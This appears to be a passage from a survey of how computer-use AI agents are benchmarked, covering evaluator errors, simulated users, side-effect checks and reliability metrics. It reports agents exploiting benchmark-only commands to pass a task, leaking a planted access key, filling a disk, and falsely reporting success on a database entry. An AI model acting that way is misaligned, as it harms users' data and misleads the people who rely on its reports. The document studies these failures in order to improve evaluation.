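| All | 150 | 16 (10.7%) | 7 (4.7%) | 15.3% |

In one WebArena run, the agent correctly listed five book recommendations, but the evaluator rejected the answer. One OSWorld task required the agent to report the battery percentage on a virtual machine that has no battery. The OSWorld runs used the version that XLANG Lab had spent two months repairing, so faulty tasks can remain after a round of repairs.

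The 15.3% is a rough estimate, with a 95% confidence interval of 10.4% to 22.0%. On the 104 runs that every rater labeled, individual raters judged between 7.7% and 20.2% of the verdicts wrong. The rates for single benchmarks are even rougher, because each is based on a few dozen runs at most.

None of the audited tasks came from OSWorld 2.0, but its long tasks are especially vulnerable to such errors. At the 1% rate of wrong rejections considered earlier, a perfect agent would lose about a quarter of its binary completion but only about one point of partial score. To keep the loss of binary completion to 5 points, only about six of the some 2,900 checkpoints could be faulty.

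Repeating the runs wouldn't help, since a faulty script gives the same wrong answer every time. The errors also matter more as agents improve, because a wrong rejection changes a task's binary result only if the agent got everything else right. Few agents did that when the benchmark came out.

The developers' labels suggest that this problem does occur on long tasks. In 43 of Claude Opus 4.7's 108 runs and 46 of GPT-5.5's, a mismatch between the actual result and what the environment or evaluator recorded plausibly contributed to the failure. The labels also cover expired sessions and missing files, so these counts don't give a rate of evaluator errors. One clear evaluator error occurred in the visa application, where Opus 4.7 noticed the $6,000 shortfall and asked the student about it. *OSWorld 2.0* reports that the run lost its remaining credit because the evaluator didn't recognize an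 equivalent form of a correct entry.

### Credit for work not done as asked

The July audit looked only at failures, so it couldn't find runs that passed when they should have failed. Zhang and colleagues looked for evaluators that were too lenient or too strict. An AI auditor read the evaluators for 82 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, the test of long professional work. A second AI tried to refute the auditor's findings, and 158 held up, including 91 about evaluators that were too lenient and 29 about evaluators that were too strict. Most of the 158 are unconfirmed, but by running deliberately flawed or unusual solutions, Zhang and colleagues proved that 27 of the 82 tasks had an evaluator that accepted wrong work or rejected correct work.

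One of these tasks asks for a data pipeline that assigns transactions to customers. Its evaluator compares only five totals, not the customer assignments, so a pipeline that assigns every transaction to "unknown customer" gets the full score. The refund task would have the same weakness if its evaluator checked only the sheet's total, because the agent could add €210 to the wrong supplier's row and still pass.

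An agent can also pass some tests by doing nothing. τ²-bench tests customer-service agents, and in 24 of its 146 airline and banking tasks, the correct solution leaves the database unchanged. For 23 of those tasks, the evaluator checks only the database, so an empty run passes. On each of 33 other tasks, the evaluator rejected an empty run but accepted at least one near-miss, such as a run with one step missing or one value slightly wrong. It rejected only 53% of the near-misses on those 33 tasks.

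An agent may also reach the right state in a way the designer didn't intend. In Task 052 of *OSWorld 2.0*, the user wants the Deluxe Suite at a Paris hotel selected on a booking site. A moving pop-up kept obstructing GPT-5.5. The agent read the site's code and found internal commands that existed only for this task. It called them to open the checkout page and received full marks.

Whether it deserved them depends on the instruction. The user wanted the room selected and didn't say how. But the designers built the pop-up to test how agents handle a moving screen, and a real booking site wouldn't have commands made for a benchmark. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* recommends that an evaluator check exactly what the task states. If the method matters, the instruction has to specify it and the evaluator has to check it. For the refund task, the designer might allow scripts that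 edit the sheet but block the commands that load and reset the order system's data.

### Testing the evaluator

*OSWorld 2.0* checks for both kinds of error in three stages. A coding agent writes unit tests, which are small programs that give the evaluator a prepared result and check its verdict. Two people then independently do the task from start to finish. Finally, several leading agents attempt it, and the designers read their runs.

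Zhang and colleagues describe what a good set of prepared results contains. The evaluator must accept a reference solution and reject an empty run. It must also reject near-misses, and accept correct results that look different from the reference. For the refund task, the set might be:

| Prepared result | Correct partial score | Error it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Everything as in the reference | 1.00 | The reference or the evaluator is broken |
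| Nothing done | 0 | Credit for doing nothing |
| €280 in the sheet and the email | 0.40 | The amount check is too loose |
| Correct email saved as a draft | 0.60 | The evaluator doesn't check that the agent sent it |
| Order 2219 marked instead of 2291 | 0.85 | The evaluator accepts any marked order |
| "EUR 210.00", sent as a new message | 1.00 | The check is too strict about form |

The designer then deletes one check at a time and scores the prepared results again. If deleting the order-status check changes no score, none of the prepared results tests it, and the designer adds one that does. The designer also runs everything three times to see whether any verdict changes by chance.

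Human solvers can show that an instruction is unclear, which unit tests can't do because their author already knows what the instruction should mean. If one solver records €210 and the other €252 because they disagree about whether to include a 20% tax, the designer has to fix the task. Agents in trial runs find routes that neither the author nor the solvers thought of, including shortcuts like the one in Task 052 and valid solutions that the evaluator wrongly rejects.

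Some errors will still get through. Months after OSWorld 2.0 was released, Anthropic found set-up and grading scripts that needed fixing. Having a model write the evaluator doesn't yet solve this problem. Zhang and colleagues built a system that writes evaluators, and they accepted only 45% of the correct reference solutions on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work.

### Scoring harmful side effects separately

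An agent can finish the task and still do damage. In Task 026 of *OSWorld 2.0*, the user wants a machine-learning project uploaded to a code-hosting site. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got full marks but also uploaded a secret access key that the designers had planted in one of the files. The agent had seen the key during the task. In another task, an agent saw that the disk had about 398 MB left and downloaded 372 MB of audio anyway, filling the disk.

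The benchmark has eight side-effect checks for a subset of its tasks. They detect leaked credentials, a full disk, damaged documents, processes the agent left running, and four kinds of weakened security settings, such as new members in a group with high privileges. The results go into a separate report and don't change the task score. This is better than subtracting points, because a combined score of 0.85 could mean either a missing order status or a leaked password.

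The main score should reflect whether the agent respects limits the user states. In a video task, the user wanted the spiders blacked out and everything else left alone, so the evaluator deducted credit when an agent's black boxes covered too much of the background.

*LegacyWorld* (Reintjes, Chand and colleagues, 2026) builds its evaluation around this distinction, with 28 Windows tasks, some in dental, clinical and accounting software. It compares the files and database records before and after each run, and accepts only the changes the task calls for. When the agent reports success, the run is a valid success if the result is right and nothing else has changed, and an invalid success otherwise. When the agent doesn't finish, the run is a valid failure if the data are intact and an invalid failure if they aren't.

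| Agent | Valid success | Valid failure | Invalid success | Invalid failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.6% | 10.7% | 10.7% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.0% | 7.1% | 14.3% | 3.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 71.4% | 14.3% | 14.3% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 42.9% | 21.4% | 28.6% | 7.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 7.1% | 85.7% | 0% | 7.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.6% | 96.4% | 0% | 0% |

These results are for older models, with one run per task and detailed instructions written by experts. GPT-5.4 did no damage, but it completed only one task. A side-effect score is useless on its own, because an agent that gives up at once will always look safe. GPT-5.4 did far better on other desktop tests, so the harness probably didn't suit it. The invalid successes overstate the damage to records, because they include lookup tasks where the agent only returned a wrong answer. In one case of real damage,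 an agent reported that it had added a new dental patient, but the database had the wrong insurance number.

For the refund task, the permitted changes are one new row, one new order status and one sent email. The evaluator has to ignore changes that the programs make on their own, such as marking an email as read, or it will flag every run. If the agent marked order 2219 by mistake, that would count as both a side effect and a missed checkpoint.

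Run B, which sent Harlow a request for €140, is an invalid success despite its partial score of 0.40. An agent that stopped before changing anything would score 0 and count as a valid failure, but it would leave the user with less to fix.

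## Designing a test with a user in it

The refund task is harder to test when someone has to answer the agent's questions. One agent might ask something at step 4, another might ask it in different words at step 60, and a third might never ask. The tester needs a user who responds sensibly in every case, but the scores aren't comparable if that user helps one agent more than another. A person would respond sensibly but would get tired, learn the task and phrase things differently each time. A fixed list of messages is the same for every agent but has no answer to a question nobody foresaw. As a compromise, most tests use a language model instructed to play the user.

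### Phases and triggers

DeskCraft keeps the user under tight control through $\Phi$, the sequence of phases in its task definition. Wang and colleagues write it as

$$\Phi = (\phi_1, \dots, \phi_K), \qquad \phi_k = (u_k, g_k).$$

Here $u_k$ is a message from the user and $g_k$ is its trigger, a condition that the harness checks after each agent turn. When the condition becomes true, the harness delivers the message, which becomes the agent's current instruction.

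To use DeskCraft's three triggers in the refund task, the designer must give the user something to decide. Suppose Harlow's latest email accepts that eight lamps were broken and offers to replace three of them instead of refunding all eight. Nothing on the computer shows which option the company prefers.

| Trigger | The user's message | What Harlow owes |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the task | The original request | €210 or €105, depending on the user's choice |
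| The agent asks | "Take the three replacement lamps." | 5 × 35 − 70 = €105 |
| 25 steps pass | "Harlow gave us a €20 credit this morning, so take that off too." | €85 |
| The agent says it is done | "Add a note to the row that three lamps are on their way." | €85 |

The step trigger interrupts every agent after the same number of steps, but agents may be at different points in the work by then. By step 25, an agent that edits the sheet with a script may already have emailed Harlow a request for €105, while an agent that works by clicking may still be reading the inbox. The quicker agent then has the harder task, because it must send Harlow a correction. A trigger tied to an event, such as a new row appearing in the sheet, would interrupt both at the same stage. The designer also has to plan for an agent that finishes in 20 steps, since the evaluator would check for €85 even though that agent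 was never told about the credit.

DeskCraft's harness checks only the current phase's trigger, so an agent that never asks about the replacements would apparently miss every later message too. The agent would fail the task, but the run wouldn't show how it handles an interruption.

The harness can also reveal that a question is needed. Kimi K2.6 gets a tool for asking the user questions only in tasks that have a phase waiting for one, so the tool's presence is a strong hint. Kimi still rarely asked, which strengthens the evidence that agents fail to ask.

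Another model, Kimi K2.5, writes the user's messages for all agents. It receives the scenario, the goal of the phase, the agent's last reply, the current screenshot, and a persona that sets the user's level of expertise and way of talking. Its prompt forbids it from inventing new requests. If the agent asks something the designer didn't plan for, the simulated user answers briefly and the phase stays open.

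The paper gives two accounts of what happens when an agent claims to have finished a phase but hasn't. According to the main text and the implementation notes, the user moves on to the next request anyway. According to the prompt, the user stays in the phase and repeats the requirement. Suppose the agent wrongly enters €210 and says it is done. Under the first rule, the user would ask for the note about the lamps and leave the error in place. Under the second, the user would point out the error and give the agent a second chance. A designer should choose between these rules in advance, because the choice can decide whether a task passes.

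### A user with limited knowledge

*OSWorld 2.0* gives its simulated user some facts about the task instead of a list of phases. When the agent asks a question, a language model answers from those facts alone. The agent can ask questions in any order and any wording, so the designer doesn't have to predict when they will come.

The designer does have to choose carefully what the user knows. In the refund task, the user should know that the company wants the replacement lamps, because only the user can supply that fact. The user should not know the price of a lamp or how many lamps Harlow accepted. Otherwise the agent could ask "How much does Harlow owe us?" and skip all three applications. *τ-Knowledge* (2026) warns that many simulated users accidentally reveal later parts of a conversation or its outcome, becoming "unwitting oracles".

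*OSWorld 2.0* reports a validation of its simulated user in which people judged whether each model's replies were reasonable. The test covered 20 intermediate states for each of 20 tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two settings of GPT-5.4 scored 100%, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 95.83%. The benchmark uses Sonnet 4.6 as its simulated user.

This result is weaker than it looks. Twenty states for each of 20 tasks would make 400 replies, but the sample may have been much smaller, because no whole number out of 400 gives 95.83%, while 23 out of 24 does. A perfect score on 24 replies is compatible with an error rate of up to about 12%. The validation also covers only single replies, and a simulated user can give reasonable replies one at a time but contradict itself over a conversation.

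A stricter check requires every reply from the simulated user in a conversation to be sound. *EgoBench* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) applies this check in a test where agents watch a short first-person video and carry out the wearer's requests. One model writes the user's replies. A second model checks whether each reply stays in role, follows the task's constraints, resists being talked out of the goal, and corrects the agent when it contradicts itself. It sends bad replies back for rewriting. A third model keeps a summary of what the agent has finished. The share of conversations with no faulty replies rose from 89.4% to 97.7% with Qwen3.5-397B playing the user, and from 94.0% to 96.8% with GPT-5.6 Luna.

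A model did the judging, so the figures may miss faults that a person would notice. Without the checks, about one conversation in nine contained a faulty reply from the user. That is a small problem while the best agent completes 27% to 42% of the tasks, but it would be a serious one if an agent completed 90%.

### τ-bench and its successors

Tests of customer-service agents dealt with these problems before desktop tests did. Sierra, a company that builds such agents, released τ-bench in June 2024. The benchmark has 115 retail tasks, such as changing an order, and 50 airline tasks, such as cancelling a reservation. A language model plays the customer and follows instructions that the agent can't see. The agent has to get the details from the customer, follow the company's policy, and look up and change records through tools instead of operating a screen.

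According to *Lost in Simulation* (2026), a task passes if the final database exactly matches the one correct result and the agent's replies contain the required information, which the evaluator checks by matching text. Having only one correct result makes it possible to grade a free conversation, because the customer can phrase a request in many ways as long as every version leads to the same records.

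Exact matching also catches changes that nobody requested. Sierra describes models that take the right actions and then take another without permission, such as filing a fraud dispute when the customer only needed a new card.

τ²-bench, from June 2025, added a customer who can act as well as talk. Sierra describes it as a test of whether agents can coordinate with a user and guide them toward a shared goal. An agent that helps someone fix a phone, for example, can't press the buttons itself. In the refund task, the equivalent would be a supplier portal that only the manager can log in to. The agent would have to explain what to click and then check that it had worked.

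In March 2026, Sierra's *τ³-Bench* added a banking domain and spoken conversations, and corrected tasks in the older domains. In the banking domain, agents search 698 company documents while they talk to the customer. A task needs information from 18.6 documents on average, and something the customer says partway through can change which procedure applies. Sierra's *τ-knowledge* reports that stronger agents searched again when this happened, while the weakest relied on a single search at the start.

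GPT-5.2 completed 25.5% of the banking tasks at launch. GPT-5.5 later completed 37.4%, although leading models pass more than 80% of tasks in the older domains. The 37.4% score is probably no longer the record. In August, Pinecone (2026), which sells software for searching company data, announced that agents using its product had done better on this benchmark than agents using leading models alone.

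The voice tests show how much the user's behavior can affect a score. The simulated caller may have an accent, a noisy line and little patience, and the tester can set how often the caller interrupts. Text agents without extended reasoning completed about 54% of the tasks. Voice agents completed 31% to 51% with clean audio and a caller who didn't interrupt, and 26% to 38% under realistic conditions. These conditions combine bad sound with interruptions, so impatience alone doesn't explain the drop.

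### Adding users to other kinds of test

Wang and colleagues compare DeskCraft with 11 earlier benchmarks. Only three of these give the agent anyone to talk to, and none of the three is a desktop benchmark. They are τ-bench; TheAgentCompany, which has simulated coworkers; and MobileWorld, a 2025 benchmark by Quyu Kong and colleagues. MobileWorld has 201 phone tasks and a simulated user, gives agents MCP tools, and checks the resulting state.

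Writing a conversation for every task is slow, so *SWE-DIVE* (Brehme, Steenhoek and Breu, 2026) automatically turns existing coding tasks into conversations. Each original task gives the agent a complete description of a software fault and then runs tests on the repaired program. In the new version, a language model acting as the user has the full description and the reference solution, and splits the work into smaller requests. After each turn, it writes the next message based on the agent's code changes. A second model checks that each message suits the task and the user's role.

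The roles come from SWE-chat, a study of real conversations with coding agents, in which 41% of the turns were pushback. The Expert Nitpicker makes small, precise corrections. The Vague Requester gives broad instructions and leaves the decisions to the agent. The Mind Changer reverses the goal partway through, though in the published example the simulated user changed only its instructions for repairing the fault.

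Brehme and colleagues tried the method on 11 tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, an old and fairly weak model:

| Result | One complete message | Expert Nitpicker | Mind Changer | Vague Requester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Runs that broke working features | 2 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Average turns | 1 | 3.3 | 3.4 | 2.7 |

Success didn't fall when the request came in pieces. One likely reason is that the simulated user knew the solution. In one conversation, the Nitpicker told the agent which file to leave alone and then dictated a line of code almost character by character. A simulated manager who knew that the answer was €85 could spoil the refund task in the same way by asking "Shouldn't that be 85?"

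The Vague Requester failed in the opposite way. It asked whether a correct one-line repair would cover all cases, which led the agent to rewrite much of the file and break 10 of the 13 tests that had passed before. The simulated user then said that the result looked fine. This may be realistic, since real users also approve work they haven't checked. With 11 tasks, though, a difference of one or two is weak evidence about which kind of user is hardest.

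To use the method on desktop tasks, a designer would need a replacement for the list of code changes. For the refund task, that could be a list of changed rows and sent emails, but the simulated user would then see things a real manager might not look at.

### What to measure

The overall success rate on interactive tasks mixes the difficulty of the work with the difficulty of the conversation. To separate them, the designer can run the same task in three forms:

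- In the full version, every detail is in the first message.
- In the conversation version, some details come from the user.
- In the version with missing details, the agent never gets them and has nobody to ask.

All three need the same correct result. If $S$ is the success rate, the share of the loss that the conversation recovers is

$$r = \frac{S_{\text{conversation}} - S_{\text{missing}}}{S_{\text{full}} - S_{\text{missing}}}.$$

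If an agent succeeds on 70% of tasks when given every detail, 45% when it must get some details by talking to a user, and 20% when those details are missing and it can't ask, the conversation has recovered half of the 50-point loss. The last figure matters because agents sometimes guess the missing details correctly. If this agent had scored 40% without them, the conversation would have recovered only a sixth of the loss.

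DeskCraft has no such matched versions, but EgoBench comes closer, with three modes of interaction. The best model tested completed 41.6% of tasks in the static mode, 36.2% in ordinary conversation and 27.0% in a harder mode. The tasks include users who hold back key details at first or add irrelevant ones. An agent that does well when a user volunteers everything can still be poor at finding out what is missing.

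A test needs enough tasks for each kind of interaction to score that kind separately. DeskCraft has 32 tasks that mainly test clarification, 21 for interruption and 17 for correction, so one task is worth between 3 and 6 percentage points of the score for its category. *OSWorld 2.0* has only six tasks in which the agent should ask the user a question.

The test has to show whether the agent needed to ask, not just how many questions it asked. The designer can pair each task with a version in which the answer is already on the computer. In one version of the refund task, nobody has chosen between replacements and money, so the agent should ask. In the other, the manager's choice is in a message in the inbox, and the agent should look it up.

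Suppose there are 40 such pairs. One agent asks the user a question in 24 of the 40 tasks that require one and in 6 of the 40 that don't. Another asks in all 80. A test that scores only the final desktop would give the second agent a higher score, although half of its questions wasted the user's time. Reporting the number of necessary and unnecessary questions separately avoids this problem. The tester should also record how many messages the user had to write, since two agents can reach the same result but require very different amounts of effort from the user.

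### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

A single run shows whether an agent can do a task but says little about whether it will do it again. If its chance of success on a particular task is $p$ and the attempts are independent, then over $k$ attempts

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k, \qquad \text{pass}^k = p^k.$$

The score for a benchmark is the average over its tasks, so it depends on how the successes are spread. These invented agents all complete 60% of tasks on one attempt:

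| Chance of success | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% on every task | 97.4% | 13.0% |
| 100% on 40% of tasks, 50% on another 40%, 0% on the rest | 77.5% | 42.5% |
| 100% on 60% of tasks, 0% on the rest | 60.0% | 60.0% |

The last agent is the easiest to work with, because its user can learn which jobs to give it.

DeskCraft's repeated runs of Kimi K2.6 resemble the lower rows more than the first. On the interactive tasks, pass@k rose from 27.0% with one attempt to 38.8% with six, so the agent failed about 61% of them all six times. Retrying helped more on the standard tasks, where pass@k rose from 28.7% to 45.6%. Pass^k fell on both sets, so some of the successes were also unreliable.

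For most interactive work, pass^k is the more useful figure. A user won't answer the same questions six times and pick the best result, and each failed attempt at the refund task might send Harlow another wrong email. Sierra reported that early agents based on GPT-4 completed fewer than half of the τ-bench tasks, and only about 25% when they had to succeed eight times in a row. On the banking tasks, pass^4 rose from 9.3% for GPT-5.2 to 20.6% for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5's pass^4 was more than half of its one-attempt score, while GPT-5.2's was just over a third, so reliability improved faster than the one-attempt score.

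Rankings can also change when a task must be completed on every attempt. On the *Dev Set Leaderboard* for CAR-bench, a test of in-car assistants, GPT-5.2 completed 68% of tasks on one attempt and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 67%. On all three attempts, they completed 53% and 58%. Both were least reliable on ambiguous requests, completing 42% and 46% on all three attempts. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for a cleaned-up set of τ-bench's airline tasks lists separate scores for reliability and accuracy.

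If an agent succeeds in 6 of 8 runs, we can estimate its chance of succeeding four times in a row by looking at every possible group of four runs. All four runs succeeded in 15 of the 70 groups, which gives an estimate of 21.4%. Raising 75% to the fourth power gives 31.6%, but this method overestimates on average because the 75% is itself uncertain.

In a test with a simulated user, the user's wording also varies between runs, so an agent may fail a run because the user explained something badly. The tester can read the conversations from failed runs to see how often this happens. The tester can also repeat some runs with the same user messages, but this works only while the agent asks roughly the same things.

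### Whether simulated users behave like people

The most serious objection to these tests is that simulated users are more patient and consistent than people. They read every message, answer immediately and don't forget what they said. An agent that sends a long list of questions might do well with such a user and badly with a manager who answers only part of the first question.

The designers largely accept this. Wang and colleagues say that scripted messages can't capture how varied and unpredictable real collaboration is. *τ^τ-Bench* (September 2026), a benchmark in which agents build customer-service agents for a simulated client, describes its clients and users as single models with fixed requirements. Real clients disagree with each other and change their minds. The benchmark also puts every policy fact in a document or with the client, so it doesn't measure whether an agent notices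 gaps in the requirements.

Researchers have replaced the simulated customer with people to find out how much this matters. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) uses the 165 τ-bench tasks and keeps the agent and the scoring the same, so any difference comes from the user. It compares how people and models behave in the conversation and surveys both afterwards. *Lost in Simulation*, which also used τ-bench, concludes that simulated users are unreliable substitutes for people. Both studies are about customer service, where a conversation usually concerns one order or booking. Over hours of desktop work, a real user has more time to get bored, go to lunch or forget the original request.

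An unrealistic user can raise scores by being too patient, or lower them by misstating a detail and causing an agent that did nothing wrong to fail. The ranking of agents might still hold if the bias is the same for all of them, but it may differ between agents. In DeskCraft, one Kimi model plays the user for another. In OSWorld 2.0, Claude Sonnet 4.6 plays the user for several Claude models, including itself. A model might find phrasing from a closely related model easier to follow. Neither paper tests this, but a designer could do so by rerunning some tasks with a user model from a different company.

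A test can also drop the simulation and let people judge agents on their own tasks. For *Computer Agent Arena*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a website where a person sets up a virtual desktop, writes a request and watches two unnamed agents attempt it on identical machines. The person then chooses the better agent or declares a tie, and says whether each result was correct. After filtering, the researchers had 2,201 votes on 12 agents. The site had 1,058 users, most of them paid participants.

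The site turns these votes into a ranking by giving each agent $m$ a strength $\beta_m$, with

$$\Pr(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{\beta_A}}{e^{\beta_A}+e^{\beta_B}}.$$

It then converts the strengths to a scale on which a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. All of the agents are from 2025 or earlier:

| Agent | Rating | Results judged correct | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1167 | 52.0% | 416 |
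| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1140 | 52.3% | 507 |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 1092 | 49.9% | 533 |
| OpenAI Operator | 1064 | 37.4% | 511 |
| CoAct-1 | 1043 | 41.8% | 110 |

CoAct-1 was well ahead of Claude Sonnet 4 on OSWorld-Verified in July 2025, but here Claude Sonnet 4 ranks higher. The researchers say that agents with extra tools often chose or used them badly on people's own requests. CoAct-1 has few votes, so its exact place is uncertain, but an agent can evidently look much better on a fixed set of tasks than on users' own requests.

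Correctness was the main reason people preferred one agent to another. They also gave credit for sensible planning, recovering from mistakes and asking well-judged questions, even when the agents finished tasks equally often. That may be why Operator ranks above CoAct-1 despite producing fewer correct results, though the gap in rating is small. A test that scores only the final state of the desktop would miss these other qualities.

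People's votes have their own weaknesses. When three people rated the same 100 runs, their agreement on correctness was 0.78, where 1 is perfect. Each person brings a different task, so the tester can't easily compute pass^k or rerun last month's tasks on a new model. Long tasks would also be hard to judge by watching. Someone who watched two agents handle the Harlow refund could easily prefer the one that asked a polite question and miss that it had entered €105 instead of €85.

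The two methods can check each other. A designer could have people play the manager in about 30 of the simulated tasks, with the same private facts and evaluator, and compare the agents' scores and ranking with those from the simulated user. If the ranking changes, the designer could read the conversations to find where the people and the simulated user behaved differently, then rewrite the simulated user's instructions before running the remaining tasks.

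## What current benchmarks leave out

A better simulated user would make tests more like office work, but real jobs also pause over the weekend, need approval from people who disagree with each other, and depend on websites that change without warning. Benchmarks released in 2026 include some of these conditions, but rarely combine them in one task.

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) collects finished projects from professionals in 55 fields. *MyPCBench* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2026) fills a simulated desktop with one person's accounts and history. *ClawMark* (2026) spreads each task over several simulated workdays, and *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a job among simulated colleagues for a day. *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) has agents produce office documents that take people more than two hours on average.

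### What ten benchmarks cover

The table sets these five beside five tests from earlier sections. "Changes" means that data or messages change while the agent works, and the user doesn't point it out. "Side effects" means that the grader checks for harm outside the requested result. "No" means that the benchmark's description mentions no such feature.

| Benchmark | Linked applications | Hours of work | User turns | Changes | Several devices | Several sessions | Live services | Side effects |
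|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0 | 70 of 108 tasks | Median 1.6 | 6 tasks | 10 tasks | No | No | Incidental | Some tasks |
| DeskCraft | Some tasks | Not timed | 152 of 538 tasks | No | No | No | No | No |
| Agents' Last Exam | Often | Hours to weeks | No | No | No | No | Web research | No |
| MyPCBench | 68% of tasks | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| OS-Omni | 53 of 300 tasks | No | No | No | 12 tasks | No | No | Some tasks |
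| OmegaUse-OfficeVal | Files only | Mean 2.3 | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| AutomationBench | Yes | Not timed | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| τ-bench | No | No | Every task | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| ClawMark | Yes | Not timed | One message a day | Yes | No | 2 to 6 simulated days | No | 55 of 1,537 checks |
| CoworkerBench | Yes | One simulated day | From colleagues | Yes | No | No | No | 162 of 566 checks |

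ClawMark and CoworkerBench cover the most features in the table, but their agents work through software tools and never have to operate a screen. Among the tests in which agents do operate a desktop, OSWorld 2.0 covers the most features, but some of them appear in very few tasks. About a third of its tasks (38) need only one application. Most of the challenges tagged in it appear in 22 to 46 tasks each, but only ten tasks change while the agent works, six have a moving screen, and six require the agent to ask the user a question. So at most six tasks can combine a question with a change, and the reimbursement claim is one of them.

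Six or ten tasks are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. Claude Opus 4.7 completed one of the six tasks that call for asking the user a question, which gives a 95% confidence interval of under 1% to 64% for its true success rate. It completed three of the ten changing tasks, which gives an interval of 7% to 65%. A benchmark would need about 80 tasks of the relevant kind to distinguish an agent that succeeds 20% of the time from one that succeeds 40% of the time.

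The obstacle is the labor of writing and checking tasks. The 300 tasks in OS-Omni took Shen and colleagues about 2,800 hours, or a little over nine hours each. At that rate, 80 tasks would take one person about 19 weeks, and tasks as long as those in OSWorld 2.0 would take several times as much work. That is expensive for a university group but not for a company that sells agents.

DeskCraft has enough interactive tasks, but its users follow a script because free dialogue is hard to reproduce. It therefore can't test how an agent handles a user who changes the subject or forgets a decision.

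### Professional projects without a client

Agents' Last Exam covers the widest range of work, with 1,490 task instances in 13 groups of industries. More than 250 experts submitted projects they had already finished, some of which had taken days or weeks. Only 150 instances are public, so that the rest don't leak into training data, and the plan is to swap private tasks into the public set over time.

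Most checks are programs that compare the agent's file with a reference. They often apply a pass/fail test before giving a score. For instance, an agent's program for a milling machine earns nothing if the tool would collide with something, and otherwise is scored on the accuracy of the finished surface. Reviewers send back any task that can be graded only by asking a model whether the result looks right.

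At launch in June, GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex, passed 24.0% of the public tasks, including 38.1% of the easiest group, 22.7% of the middle group and none of the 38 hardest. Claude Fable 5, running in Anthropic's Claude Code, passed 22.0% at about four times the cost. The best models now pass about 47% on Snorkel AI's leaderboard for version 1.1, though the new version may account for some of that rise.

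These scores reflect professional knowledge more than skill at using a computer. Even in the 34% of public tasks built around graphical software, agents often used scripts instead of the graphical interface. When Sun, Han and colleagues classified the failures of Claude Opus 4.7, about three quarters came from misunderstanding the job or choosing a bad approach.

The test also gives the agent no client to talk to. Before a project enters the collection, the expert has to specify the description, input files, software, deliverable and grading rules in full. This makes the task gradable but removes anything the agent might have needed to ask. OmegaUse-OfficeVal's reviewers similarly resolved ambiguities in the requests, filled in missing information and deleted subjective requirements. A vague request, with a client who could answer questions about it, would have been more like the original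 job.

### One person's accumulated computer

MyPCBench, by contrast, starts with a computer that looks as though someone has used it for years. It belongs to Michael Scott, the office manager from the television comedy *The Office*. He is already logged in to its 17 web applications, which contain 2,398 emails, 1,812 bank transactions and 402 food orders. A program generates all the records together so that they are consistent with one another. A trip to Philadelphia, for example, leaves a booking, two bank charges, boarding passes, a calendar entry and messages that mention it.

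The 184 tasks come from requests people posted in an online community for the assistant OpenClaw. Some depend on one fact, such as an airline loyalty tier. Others depend on a habit that isn't written down anywhere. To answer "What do I usually tip on food delivery?", the agent has to work out the usual tip from past orders. A language model grades each run against a list of criteria, using the full series of screenshots.

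| Model | Fully solved, June paper | Fully solved, July leaderboard | Average steps, June paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55.4% | – | 46.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39.1% | 50.5% | 45.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 29.3% | 45.1% | 45.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 19.0% | 23.9% | 43.7 |

The July figures are from Yutori's *MyPCBench Leaderboard*. Sonnet 4.6 has the same average number of steps in both sources, so its higher score probably comes from regrading the same runs. GPT-5.5 took fewer steps on average in July (43.5), which suggests new runs. None of these models is current, so the scores are a poor guide to what the best agents can do in December.

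Opus 4.6 fully solved 66% of the tasks that used one application and 36% of those that used seven or more. Tasks with more applications also take more steps, and Jang and colleagues don't separate the two effects. About three quarters of the failures they classified were of the two most common kinds, stopping too early and never opening an application that the task needed, so the agents often missed facts they could have found with a few more clicks.

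The tasks are much shorter than those in OSWorld 2.0, where Opus 4.7 averaged 318 steps. The computer also resets to the same snapshot after every task, so nothing the agent does becomes part of Michael's detailed history.

### Work that stops and resumes

Resetting the machine between tasks keeps a mistake in one task from affecting the next and gives every agent the same start, but it also rules out work that lasts for days. *WorkWorlds* (2026), a test built around a persistent simulated company, points out that even benchmarks that set many tasks in one company create or reset the environment for each task.

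ClawMark still resets between tasks, but each task runs for two to six simulated days. In one task, the agent handles an insurance claim for ¥1.2 million of fire damage. Between one day and the next, someone overwrites the rate table and a new sensor log appears, and nobody tells the agent. Nearly half of the changes in the benchmark are unannounced. The best of seven models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, earned 75.8% of the available credit, but no model fully completed more than 20% of the tasks. On the 73 tasks that last exactly three days, six of the seven did worse on the second day than on the first.

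*VibeLifeBench* (Z.Y., Qiu and colleagues, 2026) extended this to several weeks of everyday life. The models often missed changes in the simulated world, and their work became less coherent as the weeks passed.

*No Reset* (2026) measures the effect of continuing without a fresh start by running the same tasks separately and one after another in a single session. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored similarly on separate coding tasks. In the continued session, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 stayed within two points of their separate scores on average, while DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse in every setting. The share of tasks that each model solved in at least one attempt hardly changed, so DeepSeek V4 Pro could still solve about as many tasks in a long session, but less reliably.

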